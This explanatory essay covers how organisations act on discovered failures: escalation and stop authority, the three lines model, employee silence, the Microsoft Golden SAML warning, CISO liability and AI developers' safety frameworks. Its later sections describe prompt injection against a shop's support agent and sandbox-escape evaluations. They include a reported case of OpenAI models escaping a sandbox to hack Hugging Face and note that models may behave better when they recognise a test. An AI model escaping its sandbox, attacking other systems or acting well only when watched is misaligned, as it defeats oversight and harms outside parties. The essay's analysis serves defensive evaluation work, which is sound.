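# Jobs and contracts for finding failures: security architects, AI evaluators and outside consultants with authority to escalate

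## What must happen before a discovered failure changes a decision?

Many organisations employ people to work out what could go wrong and tell someone who can act on it. Banks have risk officers, nuclear plants have safety inspectors, and companies that build artificial intelligence have begun to hire for the same purpose. A security architect designs a system's protections, often before anyone builds the system, and reviews other teams' designs for weaknesses. An AI evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and checks whether the safeguards around them hold. Evaluators may work for a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) or test from outside. A consultant may do any of this under a contract that lists deliverables, such as a report and a retest after repairs.

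Security architects, AI evaluators and outside consultants all produce findings, which are documented weaknesses or failures with supporting evidence and an estimate of severity. The evidence lets other people check the finding, and the severity estimate helps a manager with forty open problems see which of them could hurt someone. Even a good finding changes nothing until someone with authority reads it, believes it and spends time or money on it.

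### Looking, being heard and halting

Suppose that two weeks before a release, an evaluator at an AI company discovers that users can get past a safeguard by spreading a forbidden request over several conversations. What happens next depends on three powers that job titles often don't distinguish.

The evaluator needs access to the version of the model that will ship, the records of what the safeguard blocked, and the engineers who built it. Without this access, she may test an older version and report a weakness the team has already fixed, or miss one it has just introduced.

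Escalation authority is the recognised right to take a finding past the people responsible for the work, to someone who can overrule them. Anyone can email the chief executive, but when the sender has this authority, the organisation expects the email and must answer it. Bank regulators put escalation in their written rules. For example, the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* (2014) makes senior managers responsible for systems to report, track and, where necessary, escalate issues until someone resolves them.

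Stop authority is the right to halt or block a release, a training run or an operation until someone resolves the finding, though a person who holds this right might not use it.

People can hold these powers in any combination. An adviser with access to everything may have no way to escalate a finding past the manager who hired her. A committee may have the right to block a launch but see only the slides that the launch team prepared.

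The risk owner is the named person who answers for a risk and decides whether to fix it or live with it. In the invented case, this might be the head of the product. If she decides to release anyway and records that decision, she has made a risk acceptance. This can be a sound outcome, since some repairs cost more than the harm they prevent. The record matters because it shows who made the choice and why. Many findings end without such a record, because the ticket stays open and the product is released without anyone deciding what to do about the risk.

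An evaluator's reporting line is the chain of managers who set her pay and tasks and decide whether she keeps her job. She is independent if the people with this power over her don't gain or lose from her findings. A quick test is to check how far up her reporting line the risk owner sits. If the risk owner is her direct manager, the person who wants the launch also writes her performance review.

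### The three lines model

Large organisations have a standard scheme for arranging all this. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history by the risk-software company Protecht, Britain's financial regulator had noted by 2003 that many firms used "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published its own version in 2013, dropped the word "defence" in 2020 and updated the text in September 2024.

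In the IIA's scheme, the first line is the managers and staff who deliver the organisation's products or services and manage the risks of doing so. The second line is specialists who help with those risks and challenge how the first line handles them. Their subjects include legal compliance, information security and quality assurance. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and examines whether the whole arrangement works. Most security architects and in-house AI evaluators would count as second-line specialists, while outside evaluators come closest to what the IIA calls external assurance providers.

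The IIA says the specialists are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", because their advice feeds into management's decisions. It approves of a chief risk officer reporting directly to the board, but that does not make the officer an auditor.

Internal audit gets much stronger guarantees. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets the chief audit executive without management present. Auditors have unrestricted access to the people, resources and data they need. In exchange, they make no management decisions and do not vouch for any activity they run or have recently run. According to Protecht, the 2026 guidance lets auditors advise on how to respond to a risk but not choose the response.

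The most independent people in the model can examine almost anything and speak to the board, but they cannot halt anything. That power stays with management, which also owns the risk. An organisation that wants a specialist to have the power to halt work has to grant it separately and accept that someone who makes operating decisions can no longer audit them impartially. For the same reason, a security architect cannot impartially certify a safeguard she designed.

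The IIA's *Statements of Position* page includes a new statement on the Three Lines Model, dated July 8, 2026, which replaces the older paper. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the accountant Mims (2026) finds the core structure intact. The risk specialist Norman Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that the second line now includes almost anyone. Information security staff design and run controls, which is first-line work, and they also challenge other people's controls. Marks would have limited the second line to people who check the work of others and report to management.

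He has a point, although the blur is older than the 2026 text. The phrase about expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, which he discusses as new, was already in the 2024 edition. In that edition, the IIA also allowed one person to hold both kinds of role. Somebody weighing a job offer therefore can't learn much from the label "second line". Some regulators still insist on the scheme. The Central Bank of the UAE, for example, requires banks to build the three lines into how they handle operational risk.

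### Whistleblowers and compliance officers

Whistleblowers are easily confused with people whose job is to find failures. A whistleblower takes information outside the expected channel, typically to a regulator or a journalist, and depends on whatever protection the law gives. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews earlier research which found that others sometimes view whistleblowers as traitors and that their careers can suffer. Someone whose job is to find failures reports them through a channel that the organisation built for bad news, and doesn't have to become a whistleblower if that channel works.

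A compliance officer checks whether conduct follows the rules. This is easier to judge than whether a system is safe, because the rules set the standard. But a system can satisfy every rule and still fail in a way the rule-writers did not foresee, especially when the technology is new. The evaluator in the invented case may have broken a safeguard that had passed every test the company's written policy required.

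### Where findings get lost

A small calculation shows why the powers after detection deserve so much attention. The numbers are invented. Suppose an organisation's products contain 100 failures. Its testers find 80% of them, half of those findings reach a decision-maker, and the decision-maker acts on 30% of what arrives. The share that ends in a repair is the product of the three rates:

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.12

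Of 100 failures, 12 get fixed. Testers miss only 20 of the other 88. Somebody inside the organisation knows about the remaining 68, but 40 of them never reach the decision-maker, and 28 reach the decision-maker but lead to no change.

| Change | Found | Reach a decision-maker | Acted on | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
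| Every finding reaches a decision-maker | 80% | 100% | 30% | 24% |
| Action rises to 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |

Even perfect testing would add only three repairs, while tripling the rate of action would add 24. Improving one stage multiplies the number of repairs by that stage's new rate divided by its old rate, so the weakest stage has the most room for improvement. A company that acts on 90% of the failures reported to it but finds only a tenth of its failures should instead buy better testing.

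The comparison assumes that changing the rate at one stage doesn't affect the others. In real organisations it probably does, and the effect could go either way. The last 20 failures may be subtle ones with weaker evidence, which decision-makers would dismiss more often, so perfect detection would fix less than 15% of failures. But acting on findings may encourage reporting. The Smith School of Business' *How Leaders Can Help Teams Find Their Voice* describes a study of work teams in which members were more willing to offer ideas where leaders had accepted ideas before. The effect was larger in teams that had started out thinking it especially risky to speak. If a higher rate of action also raised the share of findings that reach a decision-maker from 50% to 70%, the organisation would fix about half its failures instead of 36%. The calculation also counts all failures equally, although one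 severe failure can matter more than the other 99.

### Why a risk owner sits on a finding

The simplest explanation for inaction is that the risk owner pays for delay immediately, while the harm is uncertain and falls largely on other people. In another invented case, postponing a launch costs the product's unit $1 million for certain. Launching on time carries a 5% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, of which the unit bears a tenth and customers and bystanders bear the rest. The expected damage is $5 million, so delay is worthwhile for everyone taken together, but the unit's own expected loss is only $500,000, half the cost of waiting. A risk owner who considers only the unit's budget would therefore launch on time, even without any malice.

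If she launches without the repair, there is a 95% chance that the launch goes well and she looks right. The 5% chance of failure is also the least certain number in the calculation, so she can keep asking for another test or a second opinion, each request reasonable in itself, until the launch date arrives. And if she does pay for the repair and no accident follows, nobody can show her that the repair prevented one.

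Escalation helps to the extent that it moves the decision to someone who has to take more of the harm into account. A chief executive answers for the whole company's reputation and a board answers for its survival, but neither has to account for all the harm to bystanders.

### Why people keep findings to themselves

Many problems never reach a risk owner because the people who know about them stay quiet. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used a theoretical model to argue that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about potential problems on a wide scale. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they add a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

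Three years after the model, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a superior although they thought it important. When asked why, 12 people (30%) said they feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 (27.5%) feared damage to relationships, 10 (25%) thought speaking up would achieve nothing and 9 (22.5%) feared retaliation. These counts are so close that their ranking means little. It is more interesting that people cited futility about as often as fear of punishment, because a promise not to punish anyone doesn't persuade employees that speaking up will achieve something.

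Of the 34, 26 indicated that colleagues knew of the same issue and felt just as uncomfortable about raising it. Most of those who could speak about only some subjects said they could raise problems with a particular task or project, but not with the organisation more generally. One man at a non-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". If the pattern carries over to AI companies, employees will be more willing to report a broken safeguard than to report that the company's testing is unsound.

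The findings warrant caution because the interviewees were part-time MBA students at one urban university, knew the subject of the study when they volunteered, and were not selected for having jobs that involve finding failures. People in those jobs have explicit permission to bring bad news, which ought to help, but they also depend heavily on goodwill. Milliken and colleagues suggest, in what they call speculative theory, that a person with a bad label loses other people's trust, then their cooperation, and then the ability to do the job. An evaluator with that label may keep every formal right of access but find that engineers have stopped answering her questions.

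Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs that keep employees silent. They ran four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation, and found that employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company. Sometimes employees were reluctant to speak less because of intense fear than because they felt it would be inappropriate. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

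*Implicit voice theories* identifies five taken-for-granted rules about speaking up, which a 2012 blog summary of the same title lists. Employees assume that the boss identifies with whatever they criticise, and that they need solid data or a solution before they speak. They also believe that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will hurt their careers.

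A position can be designed to counter several of these. Escalation authority makes bypassing the boss part of the job. A contract that asks for findings and leaves repairs to others removes the need to arrive with a solution. Reporting to someone other than the risk owner lowers the danger to a career. The assumption that the boss identifies with what is being criticized is harder to design away, because it is often correct. The person who is told that a safeguard fails may well have approved it.

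## What can a security architect stop?

When a security architect finds a problem in a plan, fixing it may mean redrawing a diagram. Fixing it after launch may mean taking a feature away from customers who rely on it, and the risk owner will resist that more strongly.

### Reviewing a design before anyone builds it

The architect's main method is threat modelling. She draws how data moves through the planned system and marks the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. She lists what an attacker or an accident could do at each boundary and rates how likely and harmful each event would be. Then she chooses controls, which prevent or limit the harm, and writes down the risk that remains.

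Suppose an online shop with two million customers wants an AI agent to handle customer support. The product team asks for the agent to have permission to issue refunds and to read the whole customer database so that it can answer any question.

In the architect's diagram, a customer types a message, the shop's software passes it to a language model run by an outside company, the model requests records from the database, and a reply goes back to the customer. The first trust boundary is where messages arrive from people the shop can't vouch for. The second is between the model and the database, which holds private details. The third is where records leave the shop for the company that runs the model.

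She then lists threats. A customer could pose as someone else and ask for that person's address. A customer could also use prompt injection, which means writing a message that the model treats as an instruction, such as a command to fetch other people's orders. The outside company might keep the records for longer than the shop promised its customers. If every database request carries the same account name, nobody could later work out which conversation caused a leak.

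Prompt injection gets the highest severity rating because one success could expose two million records. The product team offers to add a filter that catches 99% of malicious messages. This sounds strong, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks one message will probably block similar ones, but a patient attacker also learns from each failure. The architect therefore wants a control that limits the damage when the filter fails. The database will check which customer has logged in and return only that customer's records, whatever query the model sends, so an attacker whose injection succeeds can see only his own order history.

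A dishonest seller could still hide an instruction in a delivery note, and the model might read it while serving an innocent customer with that customer's permissions, so the architect doesn't want the agent to issue refunds alone.

The architect can approve the design, approve it with conditions or refuse it. She refuses the original request and approves a narrower one. The agent may read the logged-in customer's orders, an employee must confirm each refund, and the logs must link every database request to a conversation. Someone who did not build the system must also try to break into it before launch. She lists the remaining risks in her approval, including the delivery notes and the outside company's copies of the records. If the database could not check permissions for each customer, she would refuse access to it, and the agent could launch with only the public help pages.

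### Four kinds of authority

Now suppose the head of the product wants the original version anyway, because a competitor launches next month. The effect of the architect's refusal depends on the authority her job gives her.

| Form of authority | What the product head must do to launch over the objection | What the records show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing | Whatever the architect chose to write down |
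| Mandatory review | Wait until the review ends | The architect's findings |
| Release gate | Meet the conditions or persuade someone senior to override the gate | The approval or the override |
| Exception register | Sign for the risk by name | The risk, the signer, the reason and an expiry date |

Even at the top of the profession, much of the job is giving advice. In the interview study *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022), many chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who lead a company's security, described themselves as advisers to the business. They also expected to take the blame for failures, so they carry much of the risk of decisions that other people make. One said that "if something goes wrong, you're the guy" who gets fired.

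Advice also works badly when the listener can't judge it. *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022) compares the CISO to a modern soothsayer, who interprets something frightening and mysterious for senior managers. It argues that the insecurity of the position motivates self-serving behaviour, which it calls "cyber sophistry". A written threat model partly helps, because a sceptical manager can ask a second specialist to check its boundaries and severity ratings.

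A mandatory review at least guarantees that someone checks the design, unless the company waives it in a hurry. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Growing CISO role poses risks for companies*, the CISO of a retail group says "nobody reviewed the trust model" when the group set up remote network access for 25,000 staff in ten days during the pandemic.

A release gate gives the architect authority to stop a release. In the strictest version, the software that publishes new releases will not run until she has recorded her approval. But the gate needs enough architects to keep up with submissions. If teams submit 15 designs a week and the architects can review ten, 65 designs will be waiting after 13 weeks, and managers will start asking for overrides or splitting projects into pieces too small to need review. A company can shorten the queue by reserving the gate for changes that cross a new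 trust boundary or involve sensitive data.

An exception register lets the release go ahead but requires a named risk owner to sign a risk acceptance. The architect no longer has to win the argument, but the product head has to sign a statement such as "one successful injection could expose two million records", which she may find harder than ignoring an email. The signer should be senior enough for the severity of the risk, since a junior manager can't sensibly accept a danger to the whole company.

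Exceptions need an expiry date because people forget old ones. A company that grants ten exceptions a month will have 120 open after a year if none expire and nobody fixes the underlying problems. With a 90-day limit and fixes made on time, it will have about 30. Routine renewals would undo this benefit, so it makes sense to require a more senior signer for each renewal.

### Authorization to operate

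Before a US federal agency runs an information system, a senior official must sign an acceptance of the risk and grant the system an "authorization to operate". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out this procedure in its Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2 (2018).

The system's owner documents what the system does and which controls protect it. An assessor then tests whether those controls work and reports the weaknesses, and the owner adds a plan with dates for repairing them. The authorizing official reads these documents, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and signs the decision. She can attach conditions and an end date, or replace the end date with continuous monitoring. If she refuses authorization, the agency can't start the system, or must halt it if it is already running. She may delegate the preparation to a representative but not the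 decision or the signature.

Under this procedure, one person assesses the system and another can stop it. Because the assessor can't block the launch, he has less reason to soften his report to avoid a fight over it. The authorizing official has that power, but she isn't independent. NIST expects her typically to control the system's budget or to be responsible for the work that depends on it, so she bears the consequences of delay, like the risk owner in any company. She also decides how independent the assessor must be. The procedure makes it hard to run a system without anyone deciding to accept its risks, but it can't ensure that the decision is a good one.

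### Andrew Harris at Microsoft

Andrew Harris worked at Microsoft for six years as a security architect and principal product manager, according to ITPro's *Microsoft whistleblower says firm ignored early warnings about flaw*. In 2024, ProPublica published his account of a warning that the company declined to act on, supported by interviews with former colleagues.

In 2016, while investigating a break-in, Harris began to suspect a Microsoft product that let employees log in once and then use programs both on their employer's servers and in the cloud. The product identified each user to those programs with a digital token signed with a private key. An intruder who stole the key could forge a token for any user, and the cloud service would accept it with hardly a trace. In 2018, Harris learned that forged tokens also let an intruder bypass extra login steps, such as codes sent by text message.

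Harris took the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported weaknesses need repair. Its staff answered that an attacker would first have to break into a customer's server, and that this was the "security boundary". Harris was worried about the next step, from that server into the cloud. Former employees told ProPublica that the center had no formal definition of "security boundary" at the time.

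Harris then went outside his chain of command to the team that managed the product. He proposed telling customers to switch off the single login until there was a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager replied that a public warning would alert attackers. Switching off the login would also disrupt federal employees who logged in with smart cards, while Microsoft wanted a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract, and it would give up an advantage over Okta, a competitor. Harris recalled the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

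In late 2017, the security company CyberArk published the same attack method and named it Golden SAML. Harris went back to both groups and then to his supervisors, one of whom oversaw the response center. They sent him back to the center. He did persuade one customer, the New York Police Department, to switch the feature off.

Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian state-sponsored hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from the Texas company SolarWinds. The hackers had used Golden SAML to steal data from several federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to disable the login feature, as he had proposed three years earlier.

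Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said that its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". This has some support, since a CyberArk researcher recalled other specialists asking what the big deal was. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the hackers had used the method in nine of 60 known cases, though he acknowledged that there were certainly more victims. Harris now works for a competitor, and his memory is the source for much of what the managers supposedly said.

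Even so, the case shows that access and a hearing can achieve little. Harris said that everyone he spoke to on the product side agreed the problem was huge but didn't want to act quickly. Former employees said that product managers' pay depended on releasing new features. Harris said there was "no inspector general-type thing", and he could find nobody above the product managers with different incentives.

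An exception register might have helped. A one-year exception signed in 2017 would have come up for renewal in 2018 and 2019, and each signer would have known more than the last: that attackers could read about the method, that it defeated the extra login steps, and eventually that researchers had released tools for it. Managers who wanted the Pentagon contract might still have signed every time, but the register would at least have shown when Microsoft learned of the method. Smith told the Senate in writing that the company's specialists learned of it from CyberArk's publication, but Harris says he had already reported it.

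### Whom should the security chief report to?

A chief information security officer (CISO) ranks much higher than Harris did, but her boss can still overrule her. TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* says that CISOs most often report to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's technology, and that this arrangement is typically the least effective. If the CIO wants a system running by Friday and the CISO wants it repaired first, the CIO can overrule her.

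A chief executive can overrule the CIO but may have little time for security disputes. Boards meet only a few times a year, so a CISO who reports to the board still needs someone else to settle a dispute about next week's release.

Companies differ on what a security architect can stop. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, examined firms that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014. People who filled newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the CIO. Companies may pay the closest attention to security when they create the post and later move the post into the technology department, but the study didn't follow the same posts over time.

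More recent surveys measure CISOs' status better than their authority. SecurityBrief UK's *Executive-level CISO titles surge amid rising scope strain* (2026) describes a survey of 662 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. In large enterprises, the share with executive-level titles rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. Neither a title nor access to the chief executive shows who can overrule a CISO. Splunk's *CISO Report 2025* (2025) first stated that 82% of CISOs "report directly" to the chief executive, then corrected this to "interact directly".

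There is little peer-reviewed evidence on breaches, and most of it concerns other executives. Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang found, in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, that companies with an information technology executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer a breach between 2003 and 2008. However, that executive may well have been the CIO, and critics don't want the CISO to report to the CIO.

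The effect is also uncertain. Kwon, Rees and Wang's earlier poster on the research, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives’ Structural Status*, drew on 577 incidents, 232 of them at public companies, and reported a coefficient of −0.366 for breaches, with 0.215 in brackets. If the bracketed figure is the standard error, as is customary, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.79 to 0.06. This includes zero, so the poster's data are compatible with no effect.

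A later study, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, found fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executive had expertise in information technology. This fits the idea that findings need to reach someone who understands them, but these companies may also differ in other ways. But *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches*, the security company Istari's summary of an academic paper, reports that firms that publicly disclosed having a CIO were more likely to suffer a breach. Larger companies probably attract more attacks and also list more executives, so this doesn't show that CIOs cause breaches.

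The closest comparison of reporting lines is in a doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (Gao, 2023), which compared CISOs who report to the head of technology with those who report to someone else. Greater security awareness was associated with lower operating income, but this association was weaker where the CISO reported outside the technology department. The finding favours reporting outside the department on financial grounds, but does not show whether doing so prevents breaches.

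Gao also found that, among public companies that had suffered breaches, those with better-paid technology executives tended to disclose breaches faster in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The association was weaker where the board had more cybersecurity experience. This complicates the case for the board, because its expertise evidently doesn't guarantee faster disclosure.

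None of these studies compares breach rates by whether the CISO reports to the CIO, the chief executive or the board. The argument against reporting to the CIO therefore rests on a plausible conflict of interest rather than on breach data. A comparison would be difficult because companies choose their reporting lines partly in response to the danger they face, and a stronger security team may detect breaches that a weaker one would miss. *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* (2025), a literature review, calls research on the role "nascent".

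### Personal liability

A security chief who can't stop a launch may still have to answer in court for its consequences. Two American cases have shaped how the profession thinks about this risk, and both depended on what outsiders were told.

In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The complaint contrasted public statements with internal assessments. In July 2024, a judge threw out most of the claims but let a narrow set of fraud claims over security disclosures proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later, the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its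 CISO* (2025).

Instead, the SEC dropped the whole case on November 20, 2025, "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claims again. SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* reports that SolarWinds called this a "vindication". But the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the dismissal to the agency's discretion and adds that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, so other CISOs can take only limited comfort from this.

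In October 2022, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstruction and of misprision, which means concealing a felony. Hackers had stolen data on 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company's data security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up* (2022), Sullivan tried to disguise the payment to the hackers as a bug bounty, a reward that companies pay to researchers who report weaknesses. He received three years' probation in 2023.

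An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. Sullivan's lawyers then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and an agency proceeding. On June 29, 2026, the justices declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026). The conviction therefore stands, although declining a case doesn't mean the justices endorse the lower court's reasoning.

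Sullivan was convicted of concealment, and neither his conviction nor the surviving claims against Brown made it unlawful to fail to prevent a break-in. An architect who records her objection and the name of the person who overruled it is therefore safer than one who helps hide the problem. But a regulator can use the same record to show that the company knew about a weakness while telling customers its product was secure, so the company has a reason to keep the register short.

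## Who acts on what an AI developer's own evaluators find?

A security architect can find many of a system's weaknesses on a diagram before anyone builds it. AI developers can't tell from a diagram what a model will be able to do, because its abilities come from training and they often discover them only afterwards. They therefore have internal evaluators test the trained models. How a company handles the evaluators' findings depends largely on its safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides.

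### From a threat to a report

An evaluator first has to state a threat precisely enough to test it, which means being more specific than "the model might be good at hacking". For example, an agent in training might break out of its sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and attack another organisation's computers. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Suppose an evaluator at another developer wants to know whether her company's new model could do the same.

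She builds a copy of the sandbox and places a decoy server outside it. Then she gives the agent tasks that would be easier with internet access, and counts an escape whenever it contacts the decoy. The copy sits inside a second isolated network, so a successful escape doesn't cause the accident she is trying to prevent.

Next she has to draw out the model's full ability, a step evaluators call elicitation. A model that refuses to hack may look harmless until someone gets around the refusals, so she tests a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI disclosed that the models in the July incident also had "reduced cyber refusals". She gives the model good tools and many attempts, because repetition helps her just as it helps an attacker facing a filter. If the model has a 5% chance of escaping in each independent attempt, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one escape.

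Companies' evaluations don't always elicit a model's full capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). These included best-of-N (collecting several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in writing before it answers). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

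The evaluator then compares the result with a threshold in the safety framework. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI put its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

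Many results are less clear. When it announced version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it didn't know whether they had passed them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

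The evaluator also reports the limits of her test. Her agents worked alone for two hours, while training may run many agents together for weeks. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. She sends the report to the person who can delay the training run, while there is still time to do so, and names the decision her finding should affect.

### What a clean result can support

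Suppose the evaluator runs 100 trials and sees no escapes. If the true escape rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

She can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, an escape rate above about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same bound when that number is large.

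Whether 3% is good enough depends on how often the company will run the model. With 5,000 training sessions a week, a 3% escape rate would mean 150 escapes a week. A true rate of 0.1% would still mean about five a week, yet 100 trials would show no escapes about 90% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an escape.

The trials must also be independent. If the evaluator ran ten tasks ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing on the same task, she has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

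More trials of the same kind can't fill the gaps she listed in her report. The bound applies only to conditions like those she tested, so it doesn't cover longer sessions, agents that cooperate or a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A single escape would disprove the claim that the model can't escape, which no number of clean trials can prove. A busy manager may read "no escapes in 100 trials" as "the model doesn't escape", so the upper bound and the test conditions belong next to the result.

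### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and the company asks other staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that helps choose the board.

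Neither the board nor the trust has to approve an ordinary Risk Report, although the trust can demand an outside review. A board can always overrule or replace a chief executive, but here it would do so after the decision. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

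The RSO also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and decides how to interpret unclear passages. The approval power looks like stop authority, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree, or who can remove the RSO. An officer whose job depends on the chief executive might have the right to block a launch but put that job at serious risk by using it.

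Anthropic must also share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a manager to omit an evaluator's finding without anyone noticing. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to share the complete text with all staff who had regular clearance. They now get a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

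### Reporting a breach of the policy

An evaluator may also find that the company is breaking its own rules, for instance by skipping a required test. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to report such violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer would have a conflict of interest if they had approved the launch in question.

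In February 2026, Anthropic revised its separate policy on reporting noncompliance and added more channels. Under the current rules, staff can report anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any noncompliance it confirms, keep a record and protect the person who reported it.

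The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. So a manager can't keep a serious breach from the board just by fixing it, provided the investigators classify it correctly.

The February revision also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help someone who is unsure of the rules or afraid of looking foolish. But an informal conversation doesn't start an investigation, so an evaluator who wants one should file a report.

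These channels cover breaches of the policy, but an evaluator's most important disagreement may not involve a breach. If the chief executive and the RSO follow every step and accept a risk that the evaluator considers reckless, she has no noncompliance to report. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of its procedures has the same limit, because the reviewers check whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, not whether its decisions were sound.

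### What version 3 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, dropped that language.

Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or could dramatically accelerate AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise holds only while Anthropic believes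 it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and it now states in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

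Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, discusses a second argument that bears directly on evaluators. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous test results would have made the finding easy to dispute.

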